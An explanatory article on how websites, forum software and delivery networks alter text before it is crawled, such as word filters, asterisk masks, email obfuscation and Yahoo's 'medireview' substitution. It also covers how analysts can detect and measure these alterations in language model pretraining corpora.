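# Text that websites alter before it is scraped: how to find it, measure it and handle it in language model training data

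## How a web page becomes training text, and where its words get changed

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text, mostly from the web, on which developers first train a language model. The model learns to predict the next token in a stretch of text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Baack (2024) points out in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* that there is too much text for people to write, label or review by hand, so collection and cleaning are automated.

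The text on a web page can differ from what its author typed. Forum software replaces swear words or covers them with asterisks. Delivery networks, the companies whose servers pass a site's pages on to visitors, replace e-mail addresses with a fixed phrase. Some sites publish machine translations. These are all examples of site-level rewriting, which is any automatic change that a website or its delivery network makes to text after the author types it and before a crawler receives the page. A crawler is a program that visits web addresses and stores a copy of what comes back. A model that trains on rewritten pages learns to predict the altered words along with the rest.

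### From page to token

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has crawled the web since 2008 and offers its archive for free. Its November 2026 release holds 2.2 billion pages, about 382 tebibytes before compression. The crawler prioritizes addresses near the core of the web's network of links, so a hobby forum that few other sites link to is less likely to be included. Baack warns against treating the archive as the whole web or a representative sample of it.

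Common Crawl distributes its crawls in several formats, including WARC files, which hold the server's full response with its HTML code, and WET files, which hold plain text extracted from the HTML. Anyone looking for altered text needs to know which format a corpus came from, because some changes leave evidence in the HTML that is missing from the plain text.

Extraction turns a page's HTML into plain text. The extractor has to separate the content from menus, footers and other boilerplate, and different extractors do this differently. jusText, one of the older ones, splits the page into blocks and judges each by features such as length, link density and the share of very common words. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three popular extractors over the same Common Crawl pages and applied the same filters to each output. Of the pages that survived filtering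 under at least one extractor, only 39% survived under more than one. The experiment did not look at altered text, but it suggests that a forum thread with rewritten words may end up in one corpus and not another simply because the two were built with different extractors.

Filtering and the removal of duplicates come next, and they discard most of what the crawler collected. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a pipeline that started with 252.6 billion documents. The developers dropped spam and adult sites by address, then documents that were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too few letters, or repeated themselves heavily. After a classifier picked out the English pages, 38.8 billion documents remained. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion. A last pass cut repeated passages of 500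 bytes or more from inside documents, leaving 9.7 billion documents. After further selection by topic and quality, pages from this pool supplied 76% of the tokens in the training mix. *CORTEX* (2026), which compares its own pipeline with those of four well-known web corpora, shows the same basic steps recurring.

None of these steps compares a page with what its author typed, because the pipeline has no copy of the original. Some steps may even favour altered pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes how C4, a corpus built from a 2019 crawl, leaves out every document containing a word from a list of obscene terms. A thread full of swearing would therefore pass this filter only if the forum had replaced every listed word with a mild one. This follows from the rule itself, not from a count of pages.

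Duplicate removal doesn't reliably remove altered text either. If one site carries a post as written and another carries it with two words replaced, a search for exact copies keeps both because the strings differ. A search for near-copies may catch the pair, but the *Olmo 3* developers then kept whichever copy the crawler had fetched last, altered or not. A pass that looks for repeats of 500 bytes won't catch a phrase as short as "[email protected]" in the middle of a paragraph.

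Finally, a tokenizer divides the text into tokens. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, defines a token as a subword rather than an ordinary word. The tokenizer can only use entries from its vocabulary, a fixed list that developers build from text statistics before training. A common word is often a single token, while a rare string is split into several. By this stage, a "darn" that a person typed and a "darn" that a filter inserted are identical.

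### One sentence on its way into a corpus

Suppose, as an invented example, that a user of a printer forum writes a one-sentence complaint, and the sentence undergoes every kind of change before it becomes training text.

| Point | The sentence afterwards |
|---|---|
| What the author meant to type | The damn printer is crap, so write to jo@inkshop.example or ring 202-555-0142. |
| Author's own typing | Teh damn printer is crap, so write to jo@inkshop.example or ring 202-555-0142. |
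| Forum software, on saving | Teh darn printer is crap, so write to jo@inkshop.example or ring 202-555-0142. |
| Forum software, on display | Teh darn printer is \*\*\*\*, so write to jo@inkshop.example or ring 202-555-0142. |
| Delivery network | Teh darn printer is \*\*\*\*, so write to [email protected] or ring 202-555-0142. |
| Translation layer (Spanish copy) | La dichosa impresora es \*\*\*\*, así que escribe a [email protected] o llama al 202-555-0142. |
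| Corpus builder (English page) | Teh darn printer is \*\*\*\*, so write to [email protected] or ring (marker for a phone number). |

The author typed "teh", so it is not site-level rewriting. Nor would "cr\*p" be if the author had typed it that way out of politeness, although in a corpus it can look just like a filter's output.

Forum software applies its word filter, a list of words to replace or mask, either when a user submits a post or each time the server builds the page. If the filter runs at submission, the database stores the altered text and the original is lost. *Implement post censors* (krileon, 2021), a development ticket for a community-site package, proposed censors that run before storage. If the filter runs when the page is built, the database keeps the original and only the displayed text changes. phpBB, a widely used forum package, works this way. *phpBB 3.2 Rhea Documentation*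 (Dröscher and Eames) describes a panel where the administrator enters a word and its replacement, and a personal display setting that lets each member turn the censoring on or off. That setting only makes sense if the database still holds the original.

vBulletin, another forum package, seems to have done both. In *Censored words not filtered from pop-up text*, a thread on its support forum, an administrator complains that words masked in posts showed up bare in the preview that appears over a link. Other posters explain that older versions censored on saving, whereas the newer one should leave the database untouched. One of them preferred the old behaviour. The reply was that an administrator who later took a word off the list could never get the original posts back.

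A crawler gets the altered text whether a website changes it when saving it or when displaying it. In a reply to Nayak (2025), *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*, Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl wrote that the organisation's crawler does not try to log in to websites and never sends cookies. It has no account in which to switch a filter off, so it gets the page as a guest would see it.

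The distinction does matter to someone studying the corpus, because the two kinds of filter behave differently over time. A filter that runs when a post is saved changes only posts that people write or edit after the administrator adds the rule, and those posts stay changed after the rule is removed. A filter that runs when a page is displayed applies to every post on the forum, including the oldest, and removing the rule restores the original words. Two crawls of the same old thread can therefore differ, and comparing them may reveal the original text. Common Crawl does not modify its raw files after writing them, so the comparison remains possible.

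A filter meant to change only the displayed text can also change the stored text. In a discussion below Discourse's *מדריך התייחסות למילות צפייה*, the reference guide to the forum software's word lists, the administrator of a health forum described a rule that expanded the abbreviation MGUS into the full name of the condition, with the abbreviation kept in brackets. Whenever somebody edited a post, the rule ran again on its own output and nested another copy of the full name inside the brackets. A reply traced the fault to the text editor, and an update fixed it. Apparently the replaced text had been saved back into the stored post. This is one support case, but it shows why a corpus analyst should not assume that a display filter has left the database unchanged.

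The delivery network can change a page after the forum software has produced it. Cloudflare's *Email Address Obfuscation* documents a feature that replaces e-mail addresses in a page's HTML with a link reading "[email protected]". Cloudflare turns this feature on automatically when a site signs up. A small script in the page restores the address in a visitor's browser. Lindahl's message implies that Common Crawl's crawler does not run such scripts. If so, the crawler stores the placeholder.

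When a website translates a page, it replaces the whole text. Google's patent search, which machine-translates foreign patents into English, contributed more tokens to C4 than any other website. Dodge and colleagues found that more than ten per cent of the patents in C4 came from patent offices that require a language other than English. They treat that figure as an upper bound on the machine-translated share, because many of these offices also accept a translation alongside the filing.

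Last, the corpus builder masks personal data. Soldaini and colleagues searched for e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and replaced each with a special marker in documents that contained five or fewer of them. This changed 0.02% of documents. Recent builders still include such a step. *K2-V2* (2025) lists removal of personal data among its stages and notes that it eliminates almost no documents, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports a much expanded set of identifiers. In the invented sentence, the builder's search finds the phone number but no e-mail address, because "[email protected]" contains no @ sign.

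Soldaini and colleagues could give a figure because they made the change themselves. Few studies directly measure what websites had already done to the text. A crawled page has no record of which words were replaced, and Soldaini and colleagues concede that nobody can fully inspect a corpus of this size. Estimates of how much text is altered, or how it affects a model, mostly have to start from related evidence, such as studies of machine translation or other kinds of noise.

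### Reversibility, visibility and tie to sites

A change is reversible if someone with the altered text can work out the original. A filter's rules can be treated as a function from original strings to published ones. The function is one-to-one if no two originals lead to the same published string, and many-to-one if some do. ExpressionEngine's *Word Censorship*, a manual page for a content management system, describes a many-to-one filter. The administrator can set a single phrase, such as "tisk tisk", to replace every word on the list of censored words, so the replacement doesn't show which word was there. If no phrase is set, the software prints a pound sign for each character, which at least preserves the word's length.

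A rule for a single word can also be many-to-one. The help text in *censoring configuration question*, a thread about the forum package XenForo, uses the example of replacing "dog" with "cat". On a forum where people also write about cats, a "cat" in the corpus could be original or a replacement, and changing every "cat" back to "dog" would corrupt the original ones. Whether a replacement is safe to reverse depends on how often people type it themselves. A nonsense string that nobody would type is safe if the filter "substitutes" it for only one word, but a word people commonly use, such as "darn", is not.

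Whether the change can be reversed also depends on which copy of the page one has. *An Analysis of Cloudflare's Email Address Obfuscation* explains how the link target encodes the hidden address as a series of hexadecimal bytes. The first byte is a key, and combining it with each later byte by exclusive-or (a bitwise comparison that yields 1 where the bits differ) recovers the address. For example, key 6e and next byte 04 give 6a, the letter "j". A WARC file keeps the link target, so each address can be recovered exactly. An extractor that keeps only the visible words discards the target and leaves the same two words in place of every hidden address.

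An alteration is visible if it leaves a mark that a reader could notice without seeing the original. The XenForo setting can produce visible or invisible alterations, since leaving the replacement field empty gives asterisks instead of a word like "cat". A reader who sees four asterisks can tell that something was changed, but not what it was. Deletion is the hardest case because the sentence may still read perfectly well. In Discourse, a "Replace" rule with no replacement removes the word in this way.

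Some altered forms are tied more strongly than others to particular websites. One way to measure this tie is to divide the form's frequency on a given site by its frequency in the whole corpus. Discourse lets each administrator list up to 2,000 words for each type of action, so a peculiar replacement may occur on one forum and almost nowhere else. Cloudflare's placeholder has a much weaker tie because the feature is on by default for every new customer. A strongly tied artifact is easy to miss in a random sample of pages, but simple to remove once someone has found the site.

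Random typing errors differ from these changes because they leave most uses of a word correct. If a forum has a thousand posts containing some word, and writers mistype it one time in a hundred, the errors are spread over several misspellings and 990 correct uses remain. A filter that lists the word replaces it with the same thing in all thousand posts. Collecting more posts from that forum adds enough correct uses to outweigh the typing errors, but where the filter is the cause, it only adds copies of the replacement.

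## Recognising automatic word substitution

A substitution puts one ordinary-looking word or string in place of another. How easy it is to spot in a corpus depends largely on how the filter decides that it has found a listed word. The simplest filters look for the listed letters anywhere in the text, while more careful ones accept only whole words. Suppose an administrator lists "ass" and gives "butt" as its replacement. In pseudocode, the two methods look like this:

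```
rules = [("ass", "butt")]

replace_anywhere(text):
    for each (listed, replacement) in rules:
        wherever listed occurs in text:
            put replacement in its place
    return text

replace_whole_words(text):
    for each (listed, replacement) in rules:
        wherever listed occurs in text:
            if no letter comes directly before or after it:
                put replacement in its place
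    return text
```

| Typed | Replace anywhere | Replace whole words |
|---|---|---|
| ass | butt | butt |
| classic | clbuttic | classic |
| assignment | buttignment | assignment |
| assassinate | buttbuttinate | assassinate |
| asses | buttes | asses |

Programmers call such false matches the Scunthorpe problem, after the English town whose residents could not open AOL accounts in 1996 because of four letters in its name. When a filter replaces letters instead of blocking the text, it often produces a signature string, which almost never comes from anything but a faulty substitution. The best-known example is "clbuttic" for "classic", and TYWKIWDBI's *Word for the day* (2010) adds "Pbuttport" for "Passport". But a crude filter can also produce a real word, as when "asses" becomes "buttes", which are steep, isolated hills.

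An editor can make the same mistake in a word processor. A poster in *When did "Medireview" = Medieval???*, a thread on the role-playing forum EN World, recalled a printed game book that had "dawizard" wherever "damage" should have been. Somebody had apparently replaced "mage" with "wizard" throughout without limiting the search to whole words.

Whole-word matching does not prevent errors when a word has more than one meaning. In June 2008 OneNewsNow, a news site run by the American Family Association, automatically replaced "gay" with "homosexual" in an Associated Press story about the sprinter Tyson Gay, changing his name to "Tyson Homosexual". The site had earlier changed the basketball player Rudy Gay's name in the same way. TYWKIWDBI quotes one headline as "Homosexual eases into 100m final at Olympic trials". A spell-checker would not flag any word in that headline. Names are a good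 place to look for this kind of damage because an altered name can be compared with its known form.

### Yahoo Mail and "medireview"

One of the best-documented cases began in Yahoo's free mail service, which, without telling users, replaced certain words in the HTML messages they received. *Seven Words You Can't Say on Yahoo* (2002) lists the rules. "Eval" became "review", "mocha" became "espresso" and "expression" became "statement". Yahoo also hyphenated the names of four scripting languages, changing "javascript" to "java-script" and treating "jscript", "vbscript" and "livescript" the same way. Plain-text messages arrived unchanged.

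All seven words can appear in scripts, small programs that a web page or an HTML message can run in a browser. A malicious script might steal the reader's account details. Commenters replying to dcsmith in *A Medireview Approach To Stopping E-Mail Attacks*, a discussion on the technology site Slashdot, explained the odder choices. "Eval" is a JavaScript command, "mocha" was an old name for the language, and Internet Explorer would run code that followed the word "expression" in a page's styling instructions. Yahoo confirmed the practice in July 2002. According to CBS News' *Yahoo! Can Make You Seem Like Yo-Yo*, a spokeswoman described it as one of several measures to keep e-mail secure. *Seven Words You Can't Say on Yahoo* argues that changing the words people read added no security, though changing the HTML tags would have made sense.

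The filter ignored the beginnings of words, so "medieval", which ends in "eval", became "medireview". Readers had noticed these altered words well before anyone explained them. On 11 October 2000, Emerson (2000, *reviewuated*) asked a linguistics mailing list about a sales e-mail promising that each candidate "is reviewuated in keeping with high standards". The word should have been "evaluated". Stahlke (2000, *reviewuated*) replied the same day. He took it for a deliberate blend of "review" and "evaluate" and wondered what need it filled.

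"Medireview" seems to have surfaced at about the same time. Hand of Vecna, who started the EN World thread, had seen the word in several places and asked where it came from. One reply links to a message on a University of Kansas medieval list, and the link contains the date 1 November 2000. If that is the date of the message, people on the list were already seeing the word three weeks after Emerson's question. Either way, Wiktionary's *medireview* probably dates the coinage a little late, to 2001.

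On 23 March 2001, Matt Curtin wrote in RISKS Digest, a newsletter on computer failures, that Yahoo was changing "expression" to "statement" to guard against malicious code. Not everyone who came across the altered words saw his explanation. Ten days later, another contributor passed on a question from a medieval cookery list asking why websites and mail servers changed "medieval" to "medireview".

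Users who tested the filter in July 2002 found that it no longer matched "eval" everywhere. In MetaFilter's *Minced words* (2002), one user reported sending a message containing "evaluate", "coeval" and "pressurevalve". Only "coeval" changed, to "coreview". Another found that "retrieval" and "primeval" changed, while "prevalent" and "chevaliers" did not. By then the filter evidently matched "eval" only at the end of a word.

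But the web already contained words that this version could not have produced. A Slashdot commenter counted 41 Google matches for "prreviewent", which is "prevalent" after a replacement in the middle, and 333 for "retrireview". Emerson's "reviewuated" has the replacement at the start. The simplest explanation is that Yahoo first matched "eval" anywhere and later tightened the rule. If so, the exact form of a signature string can help date the text it came from, and a test of the current filter can't establish what an older version did. When CBS News ran its own test, it found "evaluate" and "mocha" unchanged. This shows that Yahoo had dropped the "mocha" rule, but the result for "evaluate" is less informative because that word had already been safe in the MetaFilter tests.

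### How a corrupted word leaves its source

A web crawler would never have seen the private e-mails that Yahoo altered, but the altered words reached public pages when people copied them there. The best early count is in a message on Farber's mailing list, *Yahoo's editing word corruption* (Farber, 2002), which forwarded a report from the newsletter NTK dated 12 July 2002. NTK reported that Google showed over 640 sites and 1,150 separate instances of "medireview" used for "medieval", including in university papers, bibliographies, book reviews and Indian newspaper columns. *Seven Words You Can't Say on Yahoo*, published three weeks later, gives about 1,100 websites, but this may be a count of pages, since it is so close to NTK's count of instances.

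One of those pages reprinted a *New York Times* book review with the phrase "medireview chronology". *Seven Words You Can't Say on Yahoo* supposes that somebody had forwarded the review through Yahoo. That may be right, but a Slashdot user who forwarded a test message to another account found the original wording in the attachment. Yahoo was apparently changing only the text it displayed, so somebody copying the review from the screen into a web page would better explain the reprint.

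Once the word was on a page, nothing connected it to Yahoo. Slashdot commenters found it in a university course syllabus, in the rules for a Renaissance fair and throughout a scholar's CV. Wiktionary also quotes it from print, in a 2001 issue of the *Journal of Sikh Studies*, which has "medireview Sikh martyrs" and "medireview tyranny" in one sentence, and in a book from 2006, four years after Yahoo confirmed the practice. Some readers began to accept the word, including a participant in the EN World thread who decided it was a real term after finding it in college catalogues.

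This limits what a corpus builder can achieve by blocking a list of sites. "Medireview" appears in single paragraphs on hundreds of unrelated sites whose text is mostly fine. NTK also argued that the damage spread further because the replacement was hard to notice. If Yahoo had replaced the vowels with asterisks, far more people would have spotted the change and presumably fewer would have pasted it into their own pages.

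### Searching for signature strings

The search starts with a list of suspected substitution rules. Good sources are complaints in a forum's support section, administrators' announcements and strange words found during other work. The analyst then applies each rule to every word in a dictionary and keeps the outputs that are not words. The rule that changes "eval" to "review" produces "medireview", "retrireview", "primreview", "dreviewuation" and several dozen more. Proper names should be checked the same way, as one Slashdot commenter found the surname Chevalier changed to "Chreviewier".

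Generating the strings by program is safer than copying them from lists of funny examples. In *The Clbuttic Mistakes*, a thread on a strategy gaming forum, aimeeandbeatles reports about 1,560 Google results for "Buttociated Press", 1,390 for "Buttbuttination" and 1,790 for "Conbreastution". A filter would produce the first two but not the third, because changing "tit" to "breast" in "constitution" gives "consbreastution", with an s before the b. Pages with the shorter spelling probably come from people repeating the joke from memory.

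People quoting famous signature strings often inflate their counts. Coding Horror's *Obscenity Filters* retells how a reader browsing an old computer club archive found the sentence "Apple made the clbuttic mistake of forcing out their visionary". A web search for "clbuttic" then gave thousands of hits. A commenter quoted in Language Log's *More clbuttic idiocy from lexical censors on the web* found that Google reported 4,000 hits, but the number fell to 200 by the second page of results. Almost all of those seemed to go back to the Apple sentence. A raw count of "clbuttic" therefore reflects the popularity of this anecdote at least as much as the number of faulty filters.

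The analyst has to separate pages that contain a substitution from pages that discuss one. A page that contains "clbuttic" together with "filter" or "Scunthorpe" is probably discussing the error, while a page about steam engines that contains it once, in a sentence where "classic" fits, is probably an instance. Some strings also have innocent meanings. "MediReview" was a trademark for a drug-information service, and "mediareview", which Yahoo's rule makes out of "mediaeval", may just be "media review" with a missing space. To estimate the number of real substitutions, the analyst can read a random sample of the hits and multiply the total by the share that are real.

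Grouping the confirmed hits by site and checking whether the correct word also appears there helps to show where the substitution happened. If a history department's pages contain "medieval" two hundred times and "medireview" twice, somebody pasted in two damaged passages. If a forum contains "clbuttic" forty times and never "classic", its own filter is almost certainly responsible and has probably changed other words too. It would then be worth searching the forum for "buttignment", "pbutt" and "butt", the last of which a search for strange words would miss.

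### Filters that leave only ordinary words

Some filters correct spelling. Brother Tyler (2024), a staff member of the Warhammer 40,000 tabletop game forum Bolter and Chainsword, wrote that its filter covered up profanity, corrected several misspellings of "Emperor", and added the accents in names such as "Khârn" and "Ulthwé" when members left them out. It also changed links to sites that infringed copyright so that they pointed to the game's publisher. In October 2024 the staff added spelling corrections for "Slaanesh" and "Tzeentch", two more names from the game.

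Searching for strange strings won't find rules that correct spelling, because their output is what a careful writer would have typed. The sign to look for is the absence of common mistakes. If thousands of posts contain "Khârn" and none contains "Kharn", a program more likely added the circumflex than the posters did. These corrections are probably harmless for most training purposes, but they would mislead someone who used the forum to study how people spell or took its low error rate as a sign of careful writers.

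A member of the same forum complained that the profanity filter was breaking up a name needed for discussing one of the game's wars. Judging by the letters still visible, the name was probably "Nightwatch", which contains a swear word. Brother Tyler took the string off the replacement list and sent posts containing it to a moderator instead. He also added a temporary filter that he hoped would repair text the old one had already changed. A forum's rules can therefore change within a day of a complaint, and a new rule may be there to undo the effects of an earlier one.

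### The absent-word test

When the replacement is a real word, the analyst can look for the word that ought to be there. This takes an expected count, which is the word's usual rate multiplied by the size of the forum. Suppose people use "damn" 50 times per million words in comparable writing. A forum of 200,000 words should then contain it about

50 × 200,000 / 1,000,000 = 10 times.

The Poisson model is the standard way to turn an expected count into a probability. It assumes that occurrences are independent and happen at a constant rate. If the expected count is λ, the probability of finding none is e^−λ. Here λ is 10, so the probability is about 0.00005, or one in 22,000. Taken at face value, this result means that a forum with no "damn" in it almost certainly has a filter or some other rule against the word.

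The model overstates how strongly a zero count indicates filtering, partly because word rates differ between forums. People swear more on some forums than on others, and "goalkeeper" may be common on one site and missing from another that has no filter. A better model lets each forum have its own rate, drawn from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. The chance of a zero is then (1 + λ/k)^−k, where a small k means that forums differ widely. For an expected count of 10, k = 5 gives 0.004. With k = 1 it is 1/11, so about one unfiltered forum in eleven would have no "damn".

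Burstiness also weakens the test. A word that has appeared once in a thread is much more likely to appear there again, because people quote one another and stay on the subject. If the ten expected uses typically come in clumps of five, the forum should contain about two independent clumps, and the chance of having none is e^−2, or 0.14, even though the expected count is still ten.

Running many tests produces false alarms even where the Poisson model holds. Checking 5,000 words on each of 1,000 forums takes five million tests. If every word had an expected count of 10 on each forum, about 230 of the counts would be zero by chance.

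An analyst can avoid all these problems by comparing the forum with others of similar size, on the same subject, from the same years and preferably from the same country. Their counts already reflect the topic and the clumping, so the analyst needs no formula for either. Suppose that 60 such forums all contain "damn" at least four times and the suspect forum never does. If the suspect forum were just another member of the group, the chance of its having the lowest count of the 61 would be 1 in 61, or 0.016. That figure is much weaker than 0.00005, but the analyst can defend it. Some of the comparison forums may also have filters. A group of forums with counts of exactly zero, well apart from the rest, would be a sign of that.

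The forum's own earlier posts can be an even closer comparison. If its members used "damn" at a steady rate until March 2009 and never afterwards, while the subject and the regular posters stayed the same, the likely cause is a filter that alters posts when they are saved. A display filter would not produce this break, because it would change the older posts too.

A count of zero for a word doesn't prove substitution either, because the word can disappear without being replaced. Moderators may delete posts that contain it, or the software may reject them, as Bolter and Chainsword's new software can be set to do. The corpus builder may also have dropped pages that contain it, as the C4 developers did with their list of obscene terms.

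Counting the suspected replacement helps to tell these explanations apart. Suppose "darn" normally occurs 10 times per million words, so the forum should contain two. If the analyst finds no "damn" and two uses of "darn", deletion or refusal is the better explanation. Finding no "damn" and twelve uses of "darn" points to a filter that replaces one with the other. At the usual rates, five out of six uses of the two words would be "damn", so if the choices were independent, the probability of all twelve being "darn" would be about one in two billion. The true probability is higher because posters imitate one another, so their choices are not fully independent. The comparison does account for how much the forum swears in general, since a polite forum has little of either word.

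Grammar and related word forms supply further evidence, often from very little text:

- **Inflections.** A whole-word filter for "ass" leaves "asses" and "dumbass" alone. Hardly any writer would avoid the one and use the others.
- **Articles.** A filter that changes "ass" to "butt" turns "an ass" into "an butt". Yahoo's rules would have made "an expression" into "an statement". Learners of English write this too, so the analyst should check whether the site has other errors with "an".
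- **Capitals.** In the MetaFilter test, "Eval" at the start of a sentence came back as "review", without its capital.
- **Fixed phrases.** NTK noticed that Yahoo turned "free expression" into "free statement". "Facial statement" would be another good search.

None of these signs requires an estimate of how often a word should appear. On a forum where "ass" never appears, a single "an butt" may be stronger evidence of substitution than the absence of "ass". The signs are best used together, since each has innocent explanations that the others do not share.

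### Spun articles and tortured phrases

Fixed phrases are also the main way to recognise text in which a program has swapped words for synonyms throughout. People who copy articles use such programs, known as article spinners, to make the copy look new to search engines and plagiarism checkers. The swapping usually happens before the text reaches the website, so it isn't strictly site-level rewriting, but a crawler collects the result in the same way.

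The programs do the most damage to technical terms, because the words in them have their special meaning only together. "Artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness", "big data" becomes "colossal information" and "breast cancer" becomes "bosom peril". Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov, who drew attention to such wording in scientific papers in 2021, called these "tortured phrases". They work like signature strings, because each word is ordinary but an expert would hardly ever choose the combination. The original term is usually easy to guess. A search for tortured phrases also finds articles about them, which are full of examples, just as a search for "clbuttic" finds articles about that error.

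The absent-word test needs adjusting for spinners because, unlike a forum filter, a spinner may replace a word with a different synonym each time, or leave it unchanged in the next paragraph. Testing for whole terms within a document makes more sense. A ten-page article on image recognition without the terms "neural network" or "training data" is worth checking, particularly if several unfamiliar phrases appear where those terms would go.

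The analyst can also try to find the source of a spun article. The usual method is to search for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, but this works poorly on spun text. If the program changes one word in four, independently of the others, a run of five words stays unchanged about 24% of the time and a run of thirteen only about 2%. Names, dates, figures and reference lists are better guides, because changing them would ruin the article for the program's user. If two articles have the same numbers in the same order but different words between them, one is probably a spun copy of the other. Comparing them gives the analyst a list of the program's substitutions to search for elsewhere.

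## Recognising asterisks, symbols and placeholders

A mask puts asterisks, symbols, blocks or blanks in place of all or part of a word. Most masks are visible, so an analyst can begin by searching for runs of asterisks and number signs. Many hits will be star ratings, footnote marks, scene breaks in a story or the hidden digits of a card number. The analyst can remove most of these by keeping only runs that touch a letter or stand where the sentence needs a word. It takes longer to work out which word was hidden and whether the author or the website hid it.

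### What each kind of mask leaves behind

Suppose somebody types "The bastard broke my printer" on five forums with different filters.

| Kind of mask | Published sentence | What survives of the word |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | The \*\*\*\* broke my printer | Its position |
| Original length | The \*\*\*\*\*\*\* broke my printer | Its position and number of letters |
| Partial | The b\*\*\*\*\*d broke my printer | Its position, its length and two letters |
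| Symbol string | The @#$%! broke my printer | Its position, and a hint that it was a swear word |
| Blank | The broke my printer | A gap in the grammar |

Four asterisks may stand for a four-letter word or, if the filter uses a fixed-length mask, for any word on its list. When a filter accidentally masks part of a longer word, the surrounding letters can show which kind of mask it uses, because they identify the hidden letters. If a forum has both "cl\*\*\*ic" and "m\*\*\*\*cript", its filter hid three letters of "classic" and four of "manuscript", so the masks keep the original length. A forum with "cl\*\*\*\*ic" uses a fixed mask of four.

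Some filters replace a word with as many spaces as it had letters. Browsers collapse a run of spaces into one, and many extractors do the same, so the word's length may be preserved in the HTML but lost in the plain text. Searching for symbols won't find these blanks, so the analyst has to look for sentences with a missing word.

A row of mixed symbols suggests swearing, but asterisks alone don't, because an administrator can also add a competitor's name or a banned product to the word filter. If a site always uses the same string, such as "@#&", it may appear often enough to become a single token in the tokenizer's vocabulary.

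### How many words fit a mask

Of the 10,000 most common English words, roughly a thousand have four letters and so fit "\*\*\*\*". About sixty, such as "fact" and "fuse", fit "f\*\*\*", and only "manuscript" fits "m\*\*\*\*cript". If a website uses the same number of asterisks however many letters it hides, "\*\*\*\*" fits every word on the list and "f\*\*\*" fits about four hundred, but "m\*\*\*\*cript" still fits only one.

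These counts make the task look harder than it is, because a filter hides only the words on its list. If the list has ten four-letter swear words, "\*\*\*\*" has ten candidates and "f\*\*\*" probably has one or two. The words next to the mask then narrow the choice. Suppose that on similar forums without a filter "holy shit" occurs 30 times per million words, "holy crap" 15 times and "holy hell" 5 times, and that no other listed word follows "holy". The probability of each candidate for "holy \*\*\*\*" is its own rate divided by the total for all of them:

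- shit: 30 / 50 = 60%
- crap: 15 / 50 = 30%
- hell: 5 / 50 = 10%

Other text on the forum can narrow the options further. If "crap" appears there in full, it evidently isn't on the filter's list, and the probability of "shit" rises to 30 / 35, or 86%. But some cases can't be resolved, such as "he is a \*\*\*\*", where half the words on the list may fit equally well.

The "m\*\*\*\*cript" example comes from a forum for fans of the computer game *Myst*, where the filter masked a blocked four-letter word inside "manuscript". Members then started using the masked form as a swear word, so a count of "m\*\*\*\*cript" on that forum would include both filter errors and deliberate jokes, much as a count of "clbuttic" does.

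### Telling a site's mask from an author's

Some authors type "f\*ck" to soften the word, but on some forums software puts in the asterisk, and the author may not have meant to soften anything. A model that learns from those forums gets a false idea of how people there write. Anyone measuring site-level rewriting has to separate the asterisks that authors typed from those that software inserted.

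Software masks a given word the same way for everybody, but people mask it in different ways. Nozza and Hovy (2022), in *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing*, surveyed 150 language-technology papers from 2021 that quoted profanities. Hiding vowels was the most common practice, but some authors hid two letters, some the first letter and some nearly the whole word. A few papers masked the same word in two ways. Nozza and Hovy also found slips such as "b\*itch", where the author had added an asterisk without removing a letter. A filter that replaces letters would not normally make this mistake.

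The survey suggests that people who mask words independently seldom choose the same form, though academic authors may not write like forum members. Even if four people in five would choose the same form, the chance of 40 users all choosing it independently would be 0.8 to the power of 40, or about one in 7,500. The true chance is higher because forum members copy each other's habits, but if "\*\*\*\*" appeared in posts from 40 users and no other form appeared in anyone's, that would still be strong evidence that software masked the words.

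Uniform masks can also come from an author who uses a program. Nozza and Hovy released one, called PROF, that hides the first vowel of 203 profanities in five languages and can restore the words. A paper prepared with it would have uniform masks that its authors chose to add. Checking for uniformity therefore works best across many users of one site and is weak evidence about a single document.

Accidental hits are better evidence, since hardly anyone would write "cl\*\*\*ic" except as a joke. If a filter ignores spaces and has "shit" on its list, it turns "his hit single" into "hi\* \*\*\* single". One or two accidental hits in unrelated threads are enough to establish that the site has a filter, and they also show an entry on its list.

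The analyst can also check whether the word ever appears unmasked. If a forum has 300 masks and no bare instance, members are unlikely to have masked the word themselves, because somebody would have forgotten or refused. A few bare instances don't rule out a filter, because they may come from posts saved before the administrator added the rule, or from user names and page titles that the filter doesn't cover. Spellings such as "sh1t" and "s.h.i.t" next to rows of asterisks also suggest that there was a filter and that some members were trying to get past it.

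This test fails when the software considers context. Roblox, a gaming platform with many child users, replaces parts of chat messages with number signs. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) found a message in which the number signs replaced a phrase instead of single words, and took this as a sign that the filter does more than match keywords. Such a filter may hide a word in one message and leave it visible in another.

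The same study is one of the few to count masks. Kaushik and Hasan recorded video of the public chat in four Roblox games and converted it to text. By their totals, 88,273 of 2,040,839 lines (4.3%) contained a mask. The figures for the separate games add up to slightly different totals, which give 4.6%, and range from 3.0% in one game to 6.3% in another. Roblox chat isn't on the web, so an ordinary crawl would not include these lines. Roblox's filter is also strict, so a typical forum probably masks far less.

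### Keyword lists and respellings on Chinese platforms

Chinese platforms filter political and other sensitive terms as well as swearing, and each company largely decides for itself what to list. Jeffrey Knockel, Lotus Ruan and Masashi Crete-Nishihata of Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, extracted more than 180,000 blacklisted keywords from over 200 games (*Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games*, 2017). They could do this because the games filtered text on the player's device and had the lists built in.

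The researchers compared the lists to find out where they came from. Only a shared developer or publisher reliably predicted similar lists. If local governments dictated the keywords, companies in the same city or province should have similar lists, but they didn't consistently. Nor did games of the same genre, or games that regulators had approved at around the same time. The authorities hold companies responsible for what appears on their services and require game companies to submit their keyword lists, but they don't seem to hand out a central one.

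An analyst therefore can't apply one list of banned Chinese words to every site, because one company's list may be a poor guide to another's, and lists go out of date. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers uncover hidden censorship on Chinese live streaming apps* describes how Citizen Lab tracked changes to the apps' lists over a year.

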